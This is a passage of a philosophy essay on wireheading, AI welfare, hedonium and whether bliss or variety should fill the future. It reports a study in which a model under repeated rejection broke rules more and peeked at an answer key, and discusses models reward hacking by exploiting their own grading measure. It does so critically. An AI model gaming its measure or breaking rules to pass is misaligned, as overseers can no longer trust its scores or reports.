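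The case for felt value is the weakest. The centre takes no position on whether the models are conscious, and a model has no body with which to feel grass underfoot. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, quotes the philosopher Jeff Sebo, who thinks it is unclear whether a model is expressing actual feelings or "playing a character" by representing what a helpful assistant would feel. Richard Ren, one of the researchers, accepts that training may have taught models to give such responses.

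In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some AI agents could have wellbeing without being conscious. This view is natural for a desire theorist, since an agent that feels nothing might still have desires that the world satisfies. But if a model feels nothing, the text has no felt value for it, though the model may have other things at stake.

There is better evidence for stable preferences in general than in this case. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, so the choices had consequences. The models tended to avoid tedious work, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. But *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models often valued identical investment portfolios differently when the labels or the order changed, although their choices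 were otherwise quite coherent.

The choice in the life-saving test was hypothetical, so nobody died and the model didn't get an afternoon in the sun. To show that the preference was stable, researchers would have to find it again after rewording the question, swapping the order of the options and giving the choice real consequences in an ordinary task. They would also have to reconcile it with how the same model treats human lives elsewhere.

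The third interpretation, an exploited measure, fits the extreme choice best, for the reason Carlsmith gives about extreme optimisation of a rough measure. A model's choices may reflect what it generally favours when the options are gratitude and insults, but stop reflecting it when one option is a text that researchers have optimised to win such comparisons. The researchers would then have exploited their own measure, as the self-grading models exploited theirs.

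The centre's researchers optimised the inputs only for their effect on choices, yet the inputs also made the models report more wellbeing and answer more cheerfully. This counts against the idea that the inputs are a trick that affects only the choice. However, a model that has just read about sunshine and laughter may well continue in the same spirit, so its self-reports and tone could both become more positive without any lasting preference behind them. The researchers have no independent check like the facial reactions of Berridge's rats, because the model's choices, reports and tone are all text that it produces in response to the same input.

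Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, propose a more demanding standard. Besides checking that several measures agree, they ask whether the supposed state predicts what a model does outside the situation that produced it. When they repeatedly rejected the answers of the model Gemma 3 27B, it showed more signs of frustration and became more likely to break rules. The rate at which it looked at an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. This is better evidence of a state that affects behaviour generally, though the researchers call their results preliminary. Frustration in this sense also needn't feel like anything.

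Jhaveri and colleagues define functional welfare partly by how well a model represents itself as doing relative to its goals. By that definition, reading about the cosy afternoon is an odd source of welfare, because it doesn't help the model achieve anything. If the text does raise an internal signal that normally tracks success, the model is being wireheaded, and its high score is no better a measure of how well it is doing than the chess program's perfect 1 is of how well it plays chess.

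### Does reward hacking need an outside designer?

The 2026 essay published under Pearce's name rejects the comparison between human bliss and reward hacking, which means scoring highly on a measure without achieving what it was meant to track. The chess program's designer meant its reward to track good chess, but nobody designed human pleasure to track anything, so a happy person hasn't failed to achieve an intended goal.

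This is right about evolution. Natural selection shaped pleasure in ways that helped animals reproduce, but it had no purpose in doing so, and nobody has a duty to evolution to have children. Someone who uses contraception isn't cheating anyone. If the botanist should refuse the electrode, the reason can't be that she has a duty to spread her genes.

But she has purposes of her own. When she checks a description of a moss against the specimen and finds that it fits, she feels satisfied, and the feeling helps her know that the book is going well. A device that gave her the same satisfaction however many mistakes she made would break the connection between the feeling and something she cares about. This doesn't depend on an outside designer. Similarly, the realistic chess program keeps its utility function because changing it would do badly by that function. Its designer chose the function,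 but the designer's wishes don't affect the comparison of 6 with 1.

A desire can become independent of the pleasure that produced it, as with the student who came to want philosophy for its own sake. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay on learning in brains and machines, offers an explanation based on an agent that has desires and a separate process that edits them. The process only corrects errors in prediction. If the agent expects 10 points from something and gets −5, the process makes whatever the agent was thinking about less desirable. A child learns that eating sweets predicts a reward and comes to want sweets. Later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward, but the sweets already predict it, so there is no error to correct and she doesn't automatically come to want the signals.

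On this account, most people want more reward if everything else is equal, but hardly anyone wants only reward. That would explain how Yudkowsky could refuse Stock's pill even though his brain had learned from reward all his life. The essay's description of the brain is a hypothesis, and it concerns a training signal that may not be the same as felt pleasure.

Pearce could answer that people's other goals matter only because of how they feel. In posts on HedWeb, he writes that without "hedonic tone", the pleasant or unpleasant quality of experience, "nothing would matter at all", and he calls today's AI "zombie". If he is right, the botanist differs from the self-grading model. The model's perfect grade stands for a good summary that doesn't exist, but the botanist's pleasure is itself what makes her life good. This is hedonism, though, which is what the two sides disagree about, and the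 absence of a designer doesn't support it.

Even a hedonist has to worry about reward hacking. Someone who builds a pleasure device needs a way to judge it, such as users' ratings or how often they press the button, and a device could do well on either measure without making its users feel good. Portenoy's patient would have scored very highly on button presses. Under Pearce's plan to raise people's moods through their genes, future children would also have something like outside designers, who would have to choose a measure of success.

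Suppose the chess program were conscious, and setting its utility to 1 filled it with joy. Its designer could fairly complain that it had stopped playing chess, but that complaint would be about what the designer wanted and wouldn't show that the program was worse off. A hedonist would say the change had been very good for the program, while a pluralist would ask what else it had lost.

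## Whether a world should be filled with bliss

If the joyful chess program is better off than before, its designer could then make a million copies of it. That choice goes beyond what one agent should do to itself, and hedonism doesn't settle it, because it is only a theory of what is good for someone. Classical utilitarianism adds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, no matter who feels it. Anyone who accepts both claims has to ask whether people and animals are a good use of the matter and energy they take up.

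### From electrodes to hedonium

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, calls computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy "hedonium". Others call it "utilitronium", which *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) describes as fairly uniform matter and energy optimised for raw bliss. The sun gives out far more energy than all life on Earth uses, so Shulman argues that if a civilisation spread through the galaxy and used a substantial share of its resources for hedonium, the feelings of every human and animal on Earth would make almost no difference to the total.

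Suppose a colony has 1,000 units of energy a year. A person needs 10 units to stay alive, while a hedonium mind needs only 1 and feels as good as the botanist would at her steady 25.

| Use of the energy | Minds | Pleasure | Pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human lives | 100 | 900 | 100 | 800 |
| The same people on perfect electrodes | 100 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Hedonium | 1,000 | 25,000 | 0 | 25,000 |
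| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The electrodes roughly triple the total, and hedonium multiplies it by another ten. A person on an electrode still has a body to keep warm and a brain that does much besides produce pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that much of the human cortex processes detailed vision, yet people with blurry sight seem no less aware.

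If one kind of mind has welfare *w* and uses *c* units of energy, it yields *w*/*c* welfare per unit. With *E* units of energy, total welfare can't exceed *E* times the highest such ratio, and using all the energy on the kind of mind with that ratio reaches this maximum. A mixture does as well only if every kind in it has the highest ratio.

However, the most efficient mind may not be the most blissful. *The potatium shockwave* (Trammell, 2019) considers robots that spread from planet to planet making hedonium, and supposes that each improvement to a planet takes more effort than the last. Say that a planet's first 60 units of pleasure take 1 unit of effort and its last 40 take 3. With 12 units of effort, the robots could get 720 units of pleasure from twelve partly improved planets, but only 300 from three fully improved ones. They would therefore fill the universe with mediocre experiences.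 If they had limited time and found it increasingly hard to reach new planets, they would improve each one further.

If the botanist accepts the surgeon's offer of an electrode, she feels 25 units of pleasure and uses 10 units of energy. The same energy could support ten hedonium minds that feel 250 units in total. So a utilitarian who cares only about total pleasure has a reason to switch her off and run those minds instead, even though she agreed to wirehead and is as happy as anyone could be. The surgeon asked for her consent to the electrode, but for this utilitarian, her consent to being replaced would matter only through its effects on how she or others feel.

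The forum post *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area* presents this as the ultimate goal of utilitarianism and proposes sending self-replicating probes at nearly the speed of light to convert as much of the universe's "unthinking matter" as possible. Utilitarianism gives no reason in principle to exempt people, though the word "unthinking" seems to spare them, since their bodies and food could become hedonium too. A utilitarian can still object that the attempt would cause terror and war. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* concludes that for the foreseeable future even strict classical utilitarians must work for Pearce's gradients instead. These are good reasons not to start now, but they would no longer apply if the conversion became safe and painless.

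Other theories of welfare share this problem with hedonism. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for any being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. For a desire theorist, this might be a mind that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone press a particular red button once. For a pluralist, it might be a mind with deeper friendships and greater achievements than any human could manage. Shulman and Bostrom write that if such beings existed, a simple utilitarian would have to give them everything and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Replacement therefore follows from adding up welfare, whichever theory of welfare one holds. Hedonism makes the result look especially bleak because the successors may do nothing except feel good.

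One way to resist is to reject the duty to create new people. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, nobody has a duty to make hedonium, and nobody may harm existing people to make it. But a strict version also implies that people have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. The view also stops protecting humanity once the new minds exist, because their interests then count as well. Rights may offer longer-lasting protection. Someone can believe that a million hedonium minds would be better off with the botanist's energy and still think it wrong to take it from her.

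### Does negative utilitarianism avoid replacement?

Pearce accepts neither wireheading nor a utilitronium shockwave. In *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (2025), an interview with William Joy, he describes himself as a lexical negative utilitarian, meaning that he ranks outcomes by how little suffering they contain and counts happiness only to break ties. He argues that, unlike classical utilitarianism, his view doesn't oblige a superintelligence "to obliterate a blissful super-civilization" and replace it with utilitronium.

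If only suffering counts, there is no reason to replace the hundred people on perfect electrodes with hedonium, because they already feel no pain. But Pearce's version uses happiness as a tiebreaker when suffering is equal. Neither outcome contains any pain, so the one with 25,000 in happiness is better than the one with 2,500. He could reply that a tiebreaker only makes one outcome better and doesn't create a duty to bring it about, or that people would suffer from fear as the shockwave approached. But the shockwave still seems like an improvement under the first reply, and the second fails if it arrives without warning.

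He could drop the tiebreaker, but then the blissful people, the hedonium and an empty universe would all be equally good. Any small chance that pain might return would make the empty universe preferable. Critics of negative utilitarianism therefore ask why its supporters don't want to end all life. Pearce disclaims any such plan, but he thinks non-existence would have been better than life with suffering in it. He says the world has no "off switch" and that the technology to destroy it is science fiction. He also worries that talk of ending life puts people off the genetic abolition of suffering, which followers of many religions and philosophies could support. Both objections are practical, and more powerful technology could remove the first.

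Pearce also thinks negative utilitarianism supports superhuman bliss, because negative utilitarians aim to eliminate even boredom, disappointment and the faintest regret that life could have been better. This is a reason to give wonderful lives to people who can feel disappointed, but not a reason for such people to exist, since nobody is disappointed in an empty universe.

When Joy asks whether humans or human-like minds have a place in the future, Pearce answers no. "Archaic humans should be reprogrammed or retired", he says, along with the rest of the animal kingdom. Earlier in the interview he says that a person's baseline mood can be higher without changing her values or relationships, but he then calls this the "homely story" he tells conservative audiences. His plan is far gentler than a shockwave, because nobody is killed if parents choose happier genes for their children and the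 older generation dies naturally. It still replaces humanity with something else, and those who want humanity to continue may object. Pearce also says that the old genes will persist unless all prospective parents worldwide submit to editing their children's genes, so parents who refused would keep his plan from being completed.

Classical utilitarians have their own reason to worry about suffering, because hardware could be designed to maximise pain instead of pleasure. Shulman calls such hardware "dolorium" and expects it to be about as energy-efficient as hedonium. The worst pains seem stronger than the best pleasures, which may make people doubt that the two would be similarly efficient. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that this difference evolved because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, whereas no single meal or mating can add nearly as many.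 Designers of artificial minds would not have to reproduce the difference.

If hedonium and dolorium are equally efficient, a galaxy with twice as much hedonium as dolorium is good on balance by classical utilitarian standards. In a reply, Simon Knutsson points out that Shulman leaves out the cost of producing the hardware, and that hardware for pain may be cheaper or easier to make. If a given budget bought twice as much pain as pleasure, a civilisation that spent a third of its resources on dolorium and the rest on hedonium would produce equal amounts of pain and pleasure.

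### Whether a second copy adds anything

The hedonium in the example gets its total from a thousand minds with 25 units each. If they are exact copies, perhaps only one experience exists, in a thousand places. The total would then be 25, far below the 800 for ordinary people. Bostrom (2006) calls this view Unification in *Quantity of experience*. He defends the opposite view, Duplication, according to which two brains in identical states have two experiences.

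Bostrom asks us to imagine someone who is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification were true, the copy would add no pain, so making it would not be wrong on hedonistic grounds. It is hard to believe that torturing someone becomes harmless because an exact duplicate of her brain state exists elsewhere. Bostrom adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere. If Unification were also true, nobody could cause any pain or pleasure.

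Unification would also make it hard to learn from evidence. In an infinite universe, most scientists who measure the temperature of cosmic background radiation get the right answer, 2.7 kelvin, but a few get 3.1 by mistake. We can trust the measurement because correct readings are much more common. If identical experiences count only once, that difference in frequency disappears.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defended Unification with a story about two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps them piece by piece until they have changed places. Zuboff argued that you must have been on both sides all along, since there is no point at which you move to the other side. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, whichever one we call yours. This seems right, because the puzzle about who has each experience doesn't reduce the number of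 experiences.

Duplication also has odd consequences. Bostrom imagines sliding a thin sheet of insulation along the middle of every wire and component in a conscious computer. Once the two halves can no longer affect each other, there are two computers running the same program, and so two experiences. An engineer could therefore keep doubling the bliss by adding insulation until the components became too thin to work. Bostrom also argues that some systems with unreliable parts would have a fractional number of experiences. Hedonists therefore need to know how to count the minds in a piece of hardware before they can say which hardware gives the most pleasure per unit of energy.

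### Variety that benefits nobody in particular

Each copy may have its own experience and still add less value to the world than the copy before it. This claim goes beyond Bramble's view about repetition within one life, since each copy might be feeling its pleasure for the first time.

In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), William MacAskill sets out a theory of this kind that he is developing with Christian Tarsney. He compares two worlds with equally large populations. In Variety, people lead very different lives, all excellent. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. He thinks Variety is better, but two plausible principles imply the reverse. Under Pareto, an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Under Anonymity, only the number of people at each welfare level matters, not who they are.

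Suppose the world Variety contains three people with welfare of 8, 9 and 10. Pareto implies that raising the first two to 10 makes the world better. Anonymity implies that three different people at 10 are exactly as good as three copies at 10. So the three copies are better than the original three people. To avoid this conclusion, MacAskill restricts both principles to cases where the kinds of lives or experiences stay the same.

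His main reason is an intuition. He imagines a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything people have felt so far, which never happens because the universe is filled instead with another moment that is very slightly better. He thinks this would be a tremendous loss. He also argues from individual lives, since most people would rather have many wonderful experiences than relive the best one for ever, even if they would never get bored. And the first carving of Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than its thousandth replica.

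Hedonists have an answer to each of these. Nobody in the uniform universe misses the other moment. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss. Replicas may seem less valuable because they took less imagination and skill to make, but that reason doesn't apply to feelings. The critical reply *The Reified Referent* suggests that variety may be valuable only as a means, for instance to exploration. MacAskill accepts that variety has such uses but thinks Homogeneity would be worse even if it didn't. If he is right, variety makes the world better without making anyone in it better off, and people who think an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone will reject that conclusion.

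In the theory, a world is like a colour wheel lit by many small lamps. Each kind of experience is a point on the wheel, and each extra unit of welfare at a point brightens it by less than the one before. MacAskill illustrates this with the function *φ*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is the total welfare reaching one part of the wheel. If we ignore the light that spreads to neighbouring parts, 12 units of one kind of bliss are worth 12/13, or about 0.92, and no amount of that kind can be worth more than 1. The same 12 units divided equally among four kinds are worth 4 × 0.75, or 3.

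That function makes copies lose value faster than MacAskill intends. In replies to readers, MacAskill writes that "two bliss-clones is a lot better than one", because value rises almost in proportion to the number of copies until there are a great many. A thousand hedonium minds might be worth nearly a thousand times as much as one, but a galaxy full of them would not be worth a billion times as much as a planet full of them.

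Pain is a harder case for MacAskill's view. His default version treats pain like pleasure, so the badness of identical torments also has a ceiling. On the simple function, four people with different pains of 3 units each make a world worse than a million people who share one kind of agony. MacAskill admits that his view's implications for very bad worlds are hard to accept. The view also seems to have a version of the problem that Bostrom found in Unification. If an infinite universe already contains endless examples of every kind of experience, every kind already counts as much as it can, so another happy life adds no value.

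### Dividing the universe

Since these disagreements may never end, some writers ask how much each side would lose if the other got its way. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. Pluralists could think this future lacks almost everything valuable. But if hedonism is true, a future of friendship, art and discovery might waste most of the resources that could have supported happiness machines.

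The size of a world matters as much as what it contains. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, most of whose lives would presumably seem nearly ideal to us. If value grows in proportion to the resources used, even an ideal society spread across the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because people could affect roughly 20 billion galaxies. If value has a low ceiling, the common-sense utopia might already be 80 per cent as good as the best future. There is no obvious scale for comparing these two views, just as there was none for comparing the botanist's two selves.

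Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise between giving everything to humans and giving everything to super-beneficiaries, in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian would find this 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves, because advanced technology would make even their small share enormous. The compromise depends on that wealth. In the colony with 1,000 units of energy, humans would get a tenth of a unit, too little to keep one person alive for a week.

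It may be hard to keep such a promise. Digital minds could copy themselves quickly, outvote humans, and claim so many shares of an equal basic income that each payment fell below what a person needs to live. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold human rights. They compare this to protecting other minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. But they recognise a possible objection to designing minds to consent. The botanist will also approve of the electrode once the surgeon has changed what she wants, but as we have seen, her approval may prove little.

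Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, considers dividing space. People with ordinary values could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and total utilitarians could have all the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Another solution is to create very blissful and wise minds, which could satisfy both hedonists and pluralists. Suppose each group controls half the resources and thinks such minds are 80 per cent as good as its own ideal. If they use all the resources to create these minds, each group gets 80 per cent of its ideal outcome, compared with 50 per cent if each uses its half to pursue its own ideal.

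A mixture works badly when both groups want as much as possible of something very specific. If each considers the mixture only 10 per cent as good as its ideal, they should divide the resources instead. Even hedonists may face this problem among themselves. Carlsmith asks whether classical utilitarians might split into factions with slightly different ideas of the perfect pleasure, "hedonium-1, hedonium-2, etc", each regarding the others' universe as nearly worthless. A hedonist and an environmentalist might make a deal more easily, because they want different things from different places.

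Threats could ruin these bargains. A group that doesn't care about suffering could threaten to create dolorium unless the hedonists hand over their galaxies, and carrying out even a few such threats might outweigh much of the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this risk seriously but think trade is still the most likely route to a future that achieves most of its potential. MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1 per cent of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to 5 to 10 per cent.

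It is also unclear when hedonists and pluralists should make a deal. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some good bargains depend on shared ignorance, though the usual advice is to wait until everyone knows more. While neither side knows who will control more of the future, both may be willing to guarantee the loser a share. Once one side knows it has won, it has less reason to agree.

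### What people would do there

Those who received the human share would still have to decide how to live. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a hypothetical world in which machines do every task better than people, and people can adjust their own minds at will. Nobody would need a job, and many leisure activities would also lose their point. People wouldn't need to go to the gym, for example, if a pill made them just as fit.

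Technology could easily remove the feeling of boredom, but Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from living a boring life. Someone might watch the same spot on a wall for a century with unbroken fascination, and we could still think that nothing in her life was worth her interest. This is the botanist's situation at a steady 25, except that technology could now easily put everyone in it.

Bostrom thinks the pleasure would be a very large part of what made such a world good, and that people underrate it because they picture it from the outside. He adds that other good things could survive too. Pleasure could come with an appreciation of beauty or truth. People could do things for their own sake, and they could take on artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to use only a club to get a ball into a hole. Other purposes could come from relationships and traditions that require a particular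 person to take part.

A machine in this world could write a better book on mosses in a second, so the botanist's book would no longer fill a gap in human knowledge. She might write it anyway, under a rule against asking the machine for help. A hedonist would point out that she could have the same satisfaction without writing the book. Her friend's wedding is different, because her friend has asked her to come, and a better dancer could not take her place.
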